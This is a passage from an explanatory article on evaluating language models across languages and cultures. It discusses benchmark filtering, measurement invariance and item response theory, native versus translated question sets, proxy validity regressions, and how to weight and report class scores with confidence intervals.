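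To prevent such shortcuts, they also asked about each option separately, as a true-or-false question. GPT-4o's score fell by 27 points to 61.5%. The weakest model scored 21%, far below the 50% expected from guessing on a single true-or-false question, so a question presumably counted as correct only if all four judgements were right. A model that gets each judgement right 88.5% of the time, independently of the others, would then score 61%. Stricter scoring could therefore explain much of the fall, but people scored about 92% on both versions, which suggests that the models' knowledge had more gaps than their multiple-choice scores implied.

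*MultiNRC* (Fabbri, Mares and colleagues, 2025) filtered questions more strictly, keeping only those that at least three of five leading models failed. Native speakers wrote the reasoning questions in French, Spanish and Chinese, covering wordplay, grammar, traditions and local arithmetic. The final set has 1,055 questions, and the best of 14 models scored 49% in mid-2025.

That score is a poor measure of how much models know about France or Mexico in general. The filter capped the five models' average at 40% on the answers used for filtering, however much they knew. It also hides differences between cultures. Suppose writers draft 500 questions about each of two countries, and the models fail 100 about one and 300 about the other. If the designer keeps only the failures, the models appear to know equally little about both. Only the number of discarded drafts shows the difference, so designers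 should publish that number for each culture.

Filtering also affects comparisons between models. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao to judge difficulty, and reviewers could revise or replace items that these models answered too easily. Later models from the same families may have the same gaps in knowledge. Gemini wasn't among the three, which may account for part of its 13-point lead over GPT-5.5.

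Even comparisons of one model across two languages can be distorted. When Fabbri and colleagues gave models English versions of the questions involving arithmetic, average scores rose by 19 points for the Spanish questions and 12.5 for the Chinese ones. They think models recall the necessary facts more easily in English. The filter may explain some of the rise, because it removed questions that models got right in the original language but kept those they would have got right only in English. However, questions about traditions went through the same filter and gained at most 3.5 points, so the filter is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

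A set of difficult questions helps designers find errors to fix. To estimate how well a model serves people in a country, they also need a random sample of questions that no model has filtered.

### Does knowing facts amount to understanding?

The strictest filter can't answer the complaint that facts about food and holidays aren't what anthropologists mean by culture. AlKhamissi and colleagues distinguish four things that benchmark designers mean by the word. Questions about *taarof*, the Persian ritual of polite refusal, could test any of them:

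| Meaning of culture | What a test looks for | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts, traditions and symbols | What is *taarof*? |
| Preference | Shared values and attitudes | Should a host keep insisting after two refusals? |
| Dynamics | How people act and create meaning in a situation | A taxi driver says the ride is free. What should the passenger do? |
| Bias | Stereotypes and the harm they do | Does a model describe Iranians as insincere because of *taarof*? |

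AlKhamissi and colleagues find that most prominent benchmarks test knowledge or preference, and they recommend combining all four. They also want tests in which a model has to deal with competing norms as a conversation develops. Such tests would be closer to real use but much harder to score, and a designer would struggle to run them in 136 language varieties.

Some teams collect facts about a culture by searching the web for statements of the form "in this group, people believe that". In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) argue that this method can only collect stereotypes, because it records what people say about a group and misses whatever nobody thinks worth mentioning. For example, many people in the American Midwest call a fizzy drink "pop", but Americans also know this as a fact about Midwesterners, and may keep repeating it after Midwesterners stop using the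 word. Similarly, Pittsburgh still has a reputation for working-class plainness from its industrial past, although many of its residents now work in hospitals and universities.

What people say about a group can also be true, and Zhou and colleagues themselves consider such collections useful, so "only stereotypes" goes too far. Their argument applies less to native speakers who write from experience. But a writer asked for something culturally specific may well choose what foreigners already associate with the country. The group that collected sentences from family and friends for a month had a good way to avoid this, because it started from what people say to each other.

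Chen and colleagues reply that knowing local facts is necessary but not sufficient for understanding a culture. A model can't reliably interpret a local reference without the facts, though it may know them and still apply them badly. This is a reasonable defence of factual questions, as long as nobody presents a high score as proof of understanding. A low score is easier to interpret, provided that local people can answer the questions.

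Zhou and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call localisation. The designer specifies the product and its users, then tests the knowledge the product requires. A recipe app might have to suggest local substitutes for an ingredient. For a health chatbot, differences in what patients know about medicine may matter more than nationality. Starting from a product makes the choice of questions much less arbitrary, but the results apply only to that product.

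### Whose culture, and at what date?

Many people don't see their country as their main culture. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries and asked them to choose, from a list of 19 social identities, the three most important to culture. In Nigeria, 70% chose ethnicity or tribe and 27% chose nationality, compared with 26% and 48% in Mexico. The Nigerian respondents were all under 35 and answered in English, so the figures may not represent the whole country. Still, a single "Nigerian" answer key would not account for differences in ethnicity or tribe, which most of these respondents consider important to culture.

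Grouping by language helps in some places, such as Nigeria, where *Global PIQA* has separate native sets for eight languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. It helps less in Mexico, which has one set in Spanish and none in Nahuatl or Maya. In the survey as a whole, 48% chose religion, more than any other answer, and neither a country label nor a language label identifies a person's religion.

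Another recurring problem is that cultures change over time. Zhou and colleagues reviewed the limitations reported in 57 papers on culture and language technology and found that 12% mentioned data that could not keep up with these changes. *MSQA* avoids the problem by requiring answers that do not change, which excludes most living customs. Designers could include these customs by dating the answer keys, as for shared concepts.

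The writers also affect how a culture is portrayed by choosing what to ask. *Global PIQA* describes its items as snapshots specific to the people who wrote them. University researchers may know less about farming or manual trades than their neighbours, and their questions will probably reflect that. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise benchmarks that treat a few annotators as representatives of a whole group. They recommend involving communities from the start, recording why annotators chose an answer, and keeping disagreements in the data.

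A community project described in Cohere Labs' *Tongueless Lions and Hallucinating Machines* gives writers more control by having each language community write its own riddles, ten on each of ten topics, instead of translating someone else's. It began with 100 Hungarian riddles by Károly Boczka. One describes the juice of a sphere with a red cross, and the answer is Unicum, a bitter liqueur. Leading models answered 38 to 80% of the riddles correctly.

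Riddles are hard to look up, but they also test skill at solving riddles. Boczka writes that every Hungarian would recognise Unicum from the description, but the project still needs native speakers to try the same riddles as the models. Until they do, a model's failure may only mean that the riddle is obscure. Each community also chooses only two of the ten topics. The other eight are the same for everyone, so most of the outline still comes from outside the community.

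### Turning festival trivia into a question about taking part

One question in *MultiNRC* is about a traveller who wants to be in Cancún for Día de la Candelaria in 2026 and spend two full weekends at the beach. In the answer key, the traveller flies out on Friday 30 January and returns on Monday 9 February. A model has to know that the festival falls on 2 February and consult a calendar, but it doesn't need to know how people celebrate the festival. A trip from Friday 23 January to Tuesday 3 February would also include the festival and two full weekends, so the key isn't the only right answer.

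The invented questions below start with the date of the festival and go on to how people take part in it. The answers are illustrative and follow a common description of the Mexican custom, so a designer would have to check them with people who observe it.

| Version | Question | Answer | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | When is Día de la Candelaria? | 2 February | A date |
| 2 | What do Mexicans traditionally eat on that day? | Tamales | A well-known association |
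| 3 | On 6 January, colleagues in an office in Puebla share a ring-shaped bread. Lucía finds a small figure of a baby in her slice. What do the others now expect her to do? | Provide tamales on 2 February | The duty that links the two dates |
| 4 | At the same gathering, Andrés finds a figure in his slice and slips it into his pocket before anyone notices. What is he probably trying to avoid? | Having to provide tamales on 2 February | The duty, and how people feel about it |

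Version 2 is a typical trivia question. A model could answer it from the word "Mexicans" alone, especially if the other options were sushi, pizza and couscous. Version 3 doesn't name the festival or the food, so the model has to recognise the situation and know what follows from it. Version 4 asks why a person did something that the custom doesn't prescribe. Someone who has taken part in the custom will probably see the joke at once.

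Related customs make good wrong options for version 4. In France, whoever finds the charm in an Epiphany cake wears a paper crown, and in New Orleans the finder often has to bring the next cake. A model that answers "wearing a crown" has applied the French custom to Mexico. If the test also covers France, a figure hidden in a festive cake is a shared concept, but the duty to provide tamales may still be specific to Mexico.

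Informants may give other answers that could also be right. In some families, for example, the finder becomes a godparent to the Christ child and dresses a figure of him for church on 2 February. Some people in Puebla don't keep the custom at all, so the answer key also has to state whose custom it describes.

All the options in version 4 should also be things that a person might want to avoid. A model can infer from the hiding alone that the figure brings some unwelcome consequence, so it could rule out an option like "receiving a prize" without any knowledge of Mexico.

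## Checking the classes against models' answers

A designer can give the questions to many models and look for answers that don't fit the classes. For example, if a sum about lamps is much harder in Swahili than the other sums, something besides arithmetic is affecting the score.

Psychologists call the property at stake measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the standard definition:

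*F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)*

X is the score, ξ is the ability the test should measure, y is a particular level of that ability, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that, at any given level of ability, scores have the same distribution in every group. In a translated test, the groups are the language versions. A model may well be weaker in Swahili than in English, but for the equation to hold, that weakness has to account for the whole difference in its scores.

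Nobody can observe ability directly, so designers look for signs that the equation fails, either for single items or for whole sets.

### Finding items that shift between languages

An item shows differential item functioning if it is harder or easier in one language than overall ability in that language predicts. Designers can find such items with item response theory, which uses a formula for the chance of a right answer. Its simplest version is the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model:

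*P(right answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))*

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. If they are equal, the chance of a right answer is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 88% if two units higher. Software estimates both from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each item. The two-parameter version also estimates how sharply each item separates strong models from weak ones, and the three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success from guessing.

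If the designer fits the formula separately in each language, the zero point of each scale is arbitrary, so a difficulty of 0.9 in Swedish can't be compared directly with 0.5 in English. Anchor items solve this problem. These are items that seem to keep their place in the order of difficulty across languages, and the designer uses them to line up the scales:

*corrected shift = (difficulty in the target language − difficulty in English) − average of this difference for the anchor items*

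In this invented example, the anchor items have difficulties 0.4 higher in Swedish than in English on average.

| Item | English | Swedish | Difference | Corrected shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread 24 lamps over six steps | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Where does a bird with webbed feet live? | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| A sum with one badly translated phrase | −0.2 | 1.2 | +1.4 | +1.0 |

The lamp item looks harder in Swedish, but only by as much as the anchor items do. The bird item is easier in Swedish because the Swedish term, "swimming feet", contains a hint. A model with a 50% chance of answering it correctly without the hint has a 77% chance with it. For the badly translated sum, the same model's chance falls from 50% to 27%.

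If something makes every item harder, including the anchors, it looks like a general difference between the languages, and the correction removes it. This check would therefore miss a token limit that is too tight for Amharic answers.

### Shifts in translated mathematics and MMLU

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied this method to two translated benchmarks. They tested 102 models on the 250 school mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. For each benchmark, the anchors were the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages.

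They first measured how far the languages agree on the items' order of difficulty, using Kendall's W. W is 1 if all the languages put the items in the same order, and near 0 if there are many languages and their orders are unrelated. W was .544 for mathematics. In MMLU, it was .647 for science, including medicine, and .564 for the other subjects. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Global MMLU, where models' answers agree more across languages in science and mathematics than in culturally sensitive subjects.

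These results fit the idea that universal content translates better. But when Dhar and colleagues compared individual items with their English versions, an average of 48.3% of the tested mathematics items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items had shifted significantly. The average shift was 1.14 units in mathematics and 1.50 in MMLU. Across both benchmarks, they estimate that the chance of a right answer changed by about 22 percentage points on average, and by about 38 points for items with significant shifts.

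A universal concept therefore doesn't guarantee an equivalent item. Most of the MGSM problems need only arithmetic, yet nearly half of those tested became harder or easier than expected from the anchors. The statistics don't identify the cause, which could be an unusual word, an ambiguous phrase or a translation error.

The shifts also varied by language. In MMLU, they affected 21% to 27% of items in Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Japanese, but 69% in Swahili. Without Swahili, the MMLU average would be 24%. In mathematics, Swahili and Telugu had the highest share, at 63%.

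Dhar and colleagues conclude that science questions are reliably more stable across languages. Their own item results for MMLU complicate this:

| MMLU subject area | Items with a significant shift |
|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 45.1% |
| Social sciences | 35.3% |
| Business | 32.6% |
| Other | 28.2% |
| Medicine | 25.9% |
| Humanities | 23.5% |

Both results can be true. If three items have difficulties of −3, 0 and 3, each can shift by a whole unit without changing their order. Science questions may vary more in difficulty. The test also detects shifts more easily when some models get an item right and others get it wrong, because answers to an item nearly every model gets right give little information about its exact difficulty. So a designer can't assume that the science items are equivalent because W is high, or that the humanities items are equivalent because few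 of them shift significantly.

Another of their checks needs a correction. To find out whether similar European languages were inflating the agreement, Dhar and colleagues removed all the Indo-European languages and found that W rose slightly, from .544 to .560 in mathematics. But W tends to be higher when there are fewer languages. The average correlation between pairs of languages allows a fairer comparison:

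*average correlation = (number of languages × W − 1) ÷ (number of languages − 1)*

By this formula, agreement fell from .50 with all 11 languages to .45 with the remaining five. In MMLU it fell from .52 to .41. The European languages raised the overall agreement, so agreement should be lower in a test with few of them.

The exact shares of shifted items should also be treated with caution. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and different items may be difficult for larger ones. The models came from a public leaderboard where many entries are variants of the same few originals. The significance test treats them as independent, which probably makes some shifts look more certain than they are. A designer who wants to test only the strongest models may not be able to use this method, since it needs many models and a fair number of wrong answers.

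It would also help to know how many items shift when the language stays the same, which *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of bias scores, calls the noise floor. A designer could have someone reword the English items, then run the same check on the two English versions. If 15% of the items shifted between them, a 20% share in Danish would be much less worrying than it looks.

A significant shift is a reason to reread an item, but not to delete it automatically. Sometimes the cause is a translation error that can be fixed. The designer may also have classed a concept as universal when it is shared but understood differently across cultures. The item then needs a separate answer key for each culture, and deleting it would remove the difference that the shared-concept part of the test should measure.

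### Comparing local and translated questions

Differential item functioning requires the same item in two languages, so it can't compare a native set with a translated one. The designer can compare total scores instead. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) built *MultiLoKo*, a benchmark of 31 languages, for this purpose. They took paragraphs from heavily visited Wikipedia pages in each language, and annotators removed topics that were well known worldwide. Native speakers then wrote 500 short-answer questions per language. Translators put the English questions into the other languages, so each of those 30 languages has a local set and a translated set of the same size.

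The locality effect is the difference between the two scores:

*locality effect = score on local questions − score on translated questions*

Suppose a model answers 30% of the local Thai questions correctly and 42% of the questions translated into Thai. The locality effect is −12 points, so the translated test would overestimate how much the model knows about local topics. If the effect in another language were +12 points, the average effect across the two languages would be zero, even though the translated test was misleading in both.

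*MultiLoKo* found this kind of pattern. Averaged over languages, the effect was within about three points of zero for all 11 models. In single languages it was much larger, and in the most affected language it was almost 15 points when averaged over the models. The ranges for three of the best models were:

| Model | Lowest and highest effect in any language | Average over languages |
|---|---|---|
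| Llama 3.1 405B | −13 to +17 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −21 to +15 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −22 to +14 | 0.35 |

*MultiLoKo* defines the sign of the effect inconsistently, so the sizes of these numbers are more reliable than their signs. The models are also old, but their results still show how much variation an average can hide.

Some of the spread comes from chance. The published scores use half of the questions, which is 250 per set. For a model that gets about a third of them right, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about four points. With 30 languages, one or two effects of eight points or more would be unsurprising even if the sets were equally difficult. Effects of around 20 points are too large to come from chance alone.

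The locality effect also reflects more than locality. Tagalog had the second-highest average score on the local questions, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its writers asked easier ones. The English set is also culture-specific, because its writers followed the same procedure and chose topics that matter to English speakers. In most languages, then, the comparison is between questions about the speakers' own culture and questions about English-speaking cultures, so it doesn't show how models do on universal concepts.

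Hupkes and Bogoychev also had the local questions translated into English, which helps separate missing knowledge from weak command of a language. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about six points higher on average when the question was in the local language, so it seems to recall local facts more easily in that language. By contrast, the Bengali local questions ranked 26th by average score when asked in Bengali but 4th when asked in English, so the models' weak Bengali was probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of knowledge about Bengali topics.

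This comparison can go wrong for trivial reasons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to score 24 points higher in the local languages than in English, but it had answered the English questions in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Before interpreting a gap like this, the designer should read a sample of the answers.

The translation alone can also change a locality effect by several points. In *MultiLoKo*, models scored lower on questions translated by Google Translate than on the human translations, by an average of 0.4 to 5.8 points depending on the model. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) found the opposite for translations by language models. Its 25 models scored higher on these than on the human versions in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language. On Belebele, a reading test, the average rose from 94.1% to 97.7%, close to the English score of 98.8%. The study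 suggests that such translations are easier for models because they stay close to the English. Google's sentence-by-sentence translations may have made some questions impossible to answer.

The 11 models ranked in the same order by average score on local and translated questions, although scores for individual languages changed a great deal. The order of the languages changed much more than the order of the models, with a rank correlation between each model's scores by language on the two kinds of question of 0.45 to 0.88. In this benchmark, translated questions were good enough for choosing the best model overall, but not for deciding which language needed the most work.

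### When a translated test predicts a native one

Thellmann and colleagues tested more strictly whether a translated test can stand in for a native one. They gave 29 models, with 0.4 to 123 billion parameters, seven native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages, and a machine-translated MMLU in each language. Scores on the two kinds of test tended to rise together, but this could be just because strong models do well on most tests.

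Proxy validity is the degree to which the translated score predicts the native score beyond what general model strength predicts. To measure it, Thellmann and colleagues fitted two regressions for each pair of tests:

*Regression 1: native score = a + b₁ × log(model size) + b₂ × reading score*

*Regression 2: native score = a + b₁ × log(model size) + b₂ × reading score + b₃ × translated score*

The regressions are nested, meaning the second adds one predictor to those in the first. The reading score comes from Belebele in the same language. R² is the share of the variation between models' native scores that a regression explains. If the translated test adds useful information, R² should be clearly higher in the second regression.

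For Skolprov, a set of Swedish university entrance and professional exams, R² rose from .856 to .984, a gain of .128. An F-test compares this gain with the variation that remains unexplained:

*F = gain in R² ÷ ((1 − R² of regression 2) ÷ (number of models − 4))*

The formula subtracts 4 because the second regression estimates four numbers. For Skolprov, F = .128 ÷ (.016 ÷ 25) = 200. For SwedishFacts, a test of knowledge about Swedish people and events, R² rose from .353 to .388, so F = .035 ÷ (.612 ÷ 25) = 1.4. With 29 models, F must exceed about 4.2 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The translated MMLU therefore improved the prediction a great deal for Skolprov but not significantly for SwedishFacts (p = .242).

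| Native test | Culturally sensitive items | R² without translated score | Gain | Share of the remaining variation explained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | 14% | .856 | .128 | 89% | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 69% | .890 | .076 | 69% | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | 86% | .934 | .041 | 62% | Robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | 45% | .954 | .024 | 53% | Robust |
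| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 17% | .818 | .059 | 32% | Marginal |
| Danish citizenship tests | 95% | .951 | .009 | 18% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 98% | .353 | .035 | 5% | None |

Thellmann and colleagues called the evidence robust only if the gain also held up when they resampled the models and when they left out any one model family. The raw gains can be misleading. SwedishFacts has a larger gain than the Estonian exams, but model size and reading scores had already explained 95% of the variation on the Estonian exams. The translated test explained about half of the remaining variation on those exams, compared with only 5% of the remaining variation on SwedishFacts.

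Skolprov probably did so well because it covers much of the same material as MMLU. Of its 545 questions, 340 come from exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and audiologists, and another 125 come from a mathematics and physics test. Much of this knowledge is the same in Sweden as in the United States.

However, the share of culturally sensitive questions doesn't determine proxy validity. NRK-Quiz consists mostly of questions about Norwegian culture, geography and current affairs, yet the translated MMLU still predicted its scores well. Perhaps models that have learned more facts in general have also learned more about Norway. The Estonian part of INCLUDE has few sensitive questions, but the evidence for proxy validity there is marginal, possibly because it has only 224 questions. GPT-5.2 labelled which questions were sensitive, and it tends to label too many that way, so the percentages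 are approximate.

SwedishFacts also differs from the other tests in format: models have to write their own answers, whereas MMLU and the other six native tests are multiple choice. The missing gain could come from the Swedish content, the open-ended format or both. Local content is a plausible part of the explanation because the Danish citizenship tests, which are also very local but use multiple choice, have a weak gain. A designer could find out more by turning the SwedishFacts questions into multiple-choice items and repeating the analysis. Open-ended physics questions would test whether the format matters when the content isn't local.

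The controls for general strength are also imperfect. Size is a crude measure, since a recent small model can be better than an older large one, so some of the apparent proxy validity may still reflect general strength. Thellmann and colleagues partly addressed this by also controlling for each model's score on the English MMLU. Six of the seven gains remained significant, and SwedishFacts still showed no significant gain (p = .092). Familiarity with MMLU's content in English therefore doesn't explain the results.

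Two tests aren't interchangeable just because scores on one predict scores on the other very well. If every model scored exactly 20 points higher on the translated test than on the native one, the prediction would be perfect but the translated scores would be far too high. Prediction is also easier when models differ as widely in size as these did. The same five models were at the top on Skolprov and the translated MMLU, but only one was in the top three on both, so someone choosing between the strongest models would still need the native test.

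### Comparing test scores with human judgements

A native test may not be the best standard for a translated one if the designer cares more about which models people prefer. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores of 30 models with their rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

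This review reported the correlations mentioned earlier, 0.68 for native benchmarks and 0.47 for translated ones, from a single comparison in Chinese. The native benchmark was CMMLU, a set of questions from Chinese exams, and the translated one was a machine translation of MMLU. The correlation for Global MMLU was only slightly higher, at 0.487.

The result supports using local tests, but it comes from one native test in one language. With 30 models, the 95% interval around a correlation of .68 runs from roughly .42 to .84. The same models took all the tests, so the difference between the correlations may be more certain than this interval suggests.

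Scores on some translated tests also correlated more strongly with the votes than scores on the native test did. In Chinese, the correlation was .855 for MGSM's translated mathematics problems and .818 for ARC, a translated science test. The subject of a test may therefore matter more than where its questions come from. In the data Wu and colleagues examined from Chatbot Arena and a similar collection, the most common requests were for writing, followed by everyday reasoning and programming. Voters there may reward good reasoning much more often than knowledge of Chinese history.

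So the votes can't measure cultural knowledge in general. A model could get Chinese mourning customs wrong and lose hardly any votes, because few visitors ask about them. To find out how people judge a model's cultural answers, the designer would have to show them answers to cultural questions.

### What models' answers can't show

Passing all these statistical checks doesn't show that people in a culture read an item as the designer intended. For example, the earlier item about a host's offer of food has the answer key "Accept and say thank you", which ignores *taarof*. If every model makes the same mistake and applies the American custom in both English and Persian, they will all give the key's answer, and the item will be equally easy in both languages and show no shift.

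The check might catch the error if some models' answers in Persian followed *taarof* and refused the food. The item would then seem unusually hard in Persian, and someone might reread it. Catching the error would therefore depend on which models were tested. The other checks have the same weakness, because two tests that share a wrong assumption can predict each other very well.

Sühr and colleagues argue that a test designed for people may measure something different when a model takes it, because its designers calibrated it on human answers. Conversely, an item that is equally difficult for models in two languages may not be equally clear to people who speak them. A rare word may also make an item difficult for models even though Persian speakers find the item natural.

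The designer therefore still needs answers from people in each culture. These people should see the items that shifted most and a random sample of the items that looked fine. If they find that 6 items in a sample of 60 are misleading, then about 60 of the 600 items that looked fine probably are too. Further testing on models would not have revealed that number.

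## Scoring and reporting the results

Once people in each culture have checked the items, the designer has to decide how to combine the scores. A single average is the simplest result to publish, but which model scores highest can depend on how much weight the average gives to universal, shared and culture-specific concepts.

Suppose model A scores 90% on universal concepts, 60% on shared concepts that cultures interpret differently and 50% on culture-specific concepts. Model B scores 80%, 70% and 60%.

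| Weights (universal / shared / culture-specific) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 70 / 15 / 15 | 79.5% | 75.5% |

Model A scores ten points higher than model B on universal concepts and ten points lower on both shared and culture-specific concepts, so its weighted average is higher whenever universal concepts carry more than half of the weight. All of these averages are valid, but they suit different uses. A company that wants technical manuals summarised in Vietnamese might reasonably prefer A, while one that advises visitors on how to behave at a Vietnamese funeral should prefer B.

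Few designers deliberately choose how much weight to give universal, shared and culture-specific concepts. In an average over all items, each kind of concept is weighted by its share of the items, so a team that removes most of its items about greetings and family duties can end up with weights of 70, 15 and 15 percent without discussing them.

Reporting three separate scores lets readers choose their own weights. Readers who need a yes-or-no decision can also set a minimum for each class. If the minimum is 55%, B passes and A fails, however well A does on universal concepts.

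### Comparing one model's class scores

A model's three scores are not automatically on the same scale. One reason is guessing, which earns more on two-option items than on four-option ones. A common correction is:

*corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)*

Correcting for guessing widens the gap between the best Lingala scores on the parallel and native sets of *Global PIQA* from 20 points to 45 (89% against 44%). The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, which is only roughly true.

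Giving credit only when a model gets a whole contrast set right causes a similar problem. Getting 60% of sets right is harder than getting 60% of single items right, so an average of the two scores has no clear meaning. Any average that includes contrast sets should use the percentage of individual items in them that the model got right.

Subject matter also affects the comparison. Singh and colleagues found that models scored higher on the culturally sensitive questions in MMLU than on the agnostic ones, with the largest open models averaging 66.8% and 61.6%. The sensitive questions came mostly from the humanities and social sciences, where models did well, while the agnostic group contained more science and medicine, so the higher score doesn't mean that the models were better at culture than at general knowledge. In Global MMLU Lite, which has 200 questions of each kind, the models scored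 lower on the sensitive ones.

A gap between a model's scores on two classes of concepts is therefore weak evidence on its own. It is stronger evidence when other models have answered the same items. In the example above, A drops 40 points from universal to culture-specific concepts and B drops 20. Harder culture-specific items could explain why both models drop, but they are less likely to explain why A drops twice as far.

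### Whether separate scores change the ranking

Singh and colleagues recommend separate scores for culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic questions, partly because the split changed how models ranked. In each language, they ranked 14 models on the annotated sample of MMLU, then again on each group of questions. On the sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank, moving 7.3 positions in total. On the agnostic questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, moving 3.7 positions in total.

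Thellmann and colleagues found much less disagreement when they ranked 29 models on the two groups of translated questions in six languages, including the English originals. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Tau ranged from .91 to .94.

Part of the conflict comes from what each team compared. Singh and colleagues compared each group's ranking with the ranking on the full sample, where 2,058 of the 2,850 questions are agnostic. The agnostic ranking would therefore stay closer to the overall ranking even if the labels were random. The sensitive group's scores are also noisier because it has only 792 questions. Thellmann and colleagues compared the two groups directly and made them the same size, usually 741 questions each.

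The rankings are also more similar than they sound. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, and a total movement of 7.3 positions means that roughly four to seven pairs swapped order, which corresponds to a tau of .84 to .92 between the sensitive ranking and the overall one. Singh and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of the two groups, but their figures imply an average tau of at least .76 between them.

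The choice of models probably explains some of the remaining difference. The largest of Thellmann and colleagues' models will beat the smallest, which has 0.36 billion parameters, on almost any set of questions. Their 29 models form 406 pairs, and a tau of .91 means that about 18 pairs swapped order. The models fall into four size groups, and only 91 pairs are within a group. If all 18 swaps were among those 91 pairs, tau among models of similar size would be only about .60. This is the extreme case, but people usually choose between models of similar strength, so tau among similar models matters more to them than the overall figure.

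Singh and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their smallest models have 7 billion parameters, so the models' scores were closer together. The mid-size models moved most in the rankings, by an average of 1.97 places on the sensitive questions and 0.33 on the agnostic ones. The large open models moved by 0.67 and 0.21 places.

Neither comparison separates the effect of culture from the effect of subject matter. Science, technology and mathematics make up 45% of Singh and colleagues' culturally agnostic questions but only 3% of the culturally sensitive ones. A model that does better on the sensitive questions than on the agnostic ones may just be better at law and history.

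Both comparisons also used translated questions, whose cultural content is mostly American. When Thellmann and colleagues split native questions in the same way, tau was .88 in Norwegian, .87 in Estonian, .79 in Lithuanian and .63 in Swedish. The Swedish figure is weak evidence about culture, because most of the agnostic questions came from the Skolprov exams and most of the sensitive ones from SwedishFacts, where models write their own answers. Agreement between rankings on a native test and on the translated MMLU varied even more, with a tau of .89 for Skolprov but .51 for SwedishFacts.

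Scoring each class of concept separately on a translated MMLU is unlikely to change the ranking of models that vary widely in ability, though it may reorder similar ones. But separate scores would be useful even if rankings never changed. If every model scores about 90% on universal concepts and 40% on culture-specific ones, the ranking can be the same for both classes, but anyone planning to use the best model still needs to know that it gets only about 40% on culture-specific concepts.

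### Which comparisons are allowed

| Comparison | Allowed? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| One model across languages, on a parallel set | Yes | People and item statistics have shown that the versions are equivalent |
| Several models on one native set | Yes | The designer did not use some of those models to filter the questions |
| Several models on an average over languages | Yes | Every model answered the same items in the same languages |
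| One model across native sets | Only with a link | Human scores or common items connect the sets |

Comparing native scores across languages can mislead, even though a table of them looks just like a table of parallel scores. Suppose a model gets 80% on a native set in Amharic and 70% on one in Thai. If local people average 96% on the Amharic questions and 82% on the Thai ones, the model is 16 points behind them in Amharic and 12 in Thai. The model therefore comes closer to local people in Thai, although its score there is lower.

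This works only if the two groups of people are similar. If university lecturers answered the Amharic questions and teenagers answered the Thai ones, the human scores would reflect age and education as well as difficulty. *Global PIQA* has human scores for only a few languages, so most of its native scores can't be linked this way.

Common items provide a weaker link. The designer adds the same 50 checked parallel items to both tests. If the model does equally well on them in Amharic and Thai, weak command of one language is unlikely to explain the gap on the native questions. But the Thai questions could still be harder, or the model could know less about Thailand. Answers from Thai people help distinguish these explanations.

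### How much of a difference could be chance

The items in a test are a sample, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. For a score *p* on *n* independent items, the usual estimate of this sampling error is:

*standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

A score of 90% on 100 items has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or three points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about six points, in each direction, so it runs from 84% to 96%. *Global PIQA* has 100 native items per language and lists this small number as a limitation.

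Separate scores make the problem worse because each class has fewer items.

| Score | Number of items or sets | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 items | 3 points |
| 90% | 100 items | 6 points |
| 90% | 33 items | 10 points |
| 60% by set | 25 contrast sets of four items | 19 points |

The last row also contains 100 items, but giving credit by set yields only 25 results. A designer who wants to report three classes should therefore plan for several hundred items in each language, including enough contrast sets.

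The formula is unreliable near 100%. When a model gets all 100 items right, as the best one did on the Tunisian Arabic native set, it gives a margin of zero. Yet a model that gets 97% of such questions right in the long run would get 100 out of 100 about one time in twenty. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, avoids this problem. For 90 right answers out of 100, it runs from about 83% to 94%.

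When two models answer the same items, only the items on which they differ help show which is better. Suppose one model scores 90% and the other 84% on 100 items. If the first gets six items right that the second gets wrong, and the reverse never happens, a difference this one-sided would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If only the first is right on eight items and only the second on two, the scores are the same but the probability rises to 11%. Readers can do this calculation only if the designer publishes the models' answers to each item, or at least these counts.

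Chance also produces surprising results in long tables. With 136 languages, about seven scores will fall outside their 95% margins even if nothing is wrong. The languages at the bottom of the table are the most likely to have been unlucky, so it is worth testing them on new items before drawing conclusions.

These margins cover only the uncertainty from the choice of items. They don't include translation errors, wrong answer keys or variation in a model's answers to the same question. Repeated runs reduce only the last of these.

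### What developers report

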